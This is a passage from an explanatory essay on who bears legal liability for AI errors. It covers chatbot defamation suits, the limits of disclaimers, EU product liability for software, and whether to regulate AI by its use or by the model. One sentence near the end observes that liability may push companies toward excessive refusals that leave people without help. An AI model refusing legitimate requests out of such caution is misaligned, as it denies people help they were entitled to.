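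American law may be moving in a similar direction, though less clearly. In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a defamation case against Google over false accusations of sexual assault that its Bard chatbot allegedly made about him (Claims Journal, 2026). The judge hasn't decided whether Google is liable. A public figure in the United States normally has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. That is difficult to prove when no employee wrote or read the statement. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the unusual theory in this case, that the chatbot allegedly produced statements incriminating Google.

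### What a disclaimer can shift

A disclaimer can change what a reader reasonably believes, which helped OpenAI in Walters v. OpenAI. It can also support a contract between businesses. For example, an AI provider and a hospital can agree that the hospital will check every output and pay for any errors it misses. Courts will often enforce such an agreement when both sides have their own lawyers.

A disclaimer gives a provider much less protection against claims from people who never agreed to it. The Munich publishers hadn't accepted any terms about AI Overviews, and a patient whose doctor uses a model may not know that the terms exist. Professionals can't pass responsibility to the provider, as the lawyers fined for invented citations found. The Commission's draft guidelines make clear that regulators may ignore a disclaimer if the rest of the product's marketing contradicts it.

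European product liability law adds another limit. Under a directive that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude liability to someone injured by a defect. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not a lost job or a damaged reputation, so an unfairly rejected applicant would have to bring a claim under a different law.

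### Regulating the use or the model

People who want to regulate AI by its use can point out that the harm comes from the use, and that even two helplines running the same model can need different settings. Regulators of medicine, employment and education already know what harm errors cause in their fields, and deployers decide who checks the output.

The case for regulating the model is that deployers can't see or correct some of its flaws on their own. Suppose 100 hospitals each test the same tool on 300 cases and find no serious errors. Each hospital can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 1%. If the provider had to collect the results, the combined 30,000 cases would suggest a rate below 0.01%, provided the hospitals used the tool in similar ways. The provider could also warn the other 99 hospitals when one found an error. Similarly, if a flaw costs each of 1,000 deployers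 $2,000 a year, none of them would pay $500,000 to fix it, although together they lose $2 million a year.

Regulation by use also leaves out people who deal directly with the provider. Someone who asks a general chatbot about chest pain at home has no deployer to check the answer, so any check has to come from the provider or the user.

The EU combines the two approaches. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These rules don't set an error limit for any particular use, but the information providers share could help a deployer choose one.

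Liability can fill some of the remaining gaps. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) welcomes the Munich ruling as the kind of accountability AI companies need. A company that expects to pay for false statements has a reason to prevent them, even if no regulator has foreseen the problem. Liability could also make companies too cautious, since a refusal rarely leads to a lawsuit even when it leaves someone without help.

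Lawsuits work best when the victim can see the error, as Moffatt and the Munich publishers could. A patient whose chatbot never mentioned a necessary test, or an applicant who received an ordinary rejection, has no false statement to show a judge. Rules that apply before anyone complains matter more for those errors. For example, they could require deployers to audit samples of their decisions and providers to announce changes to their models.
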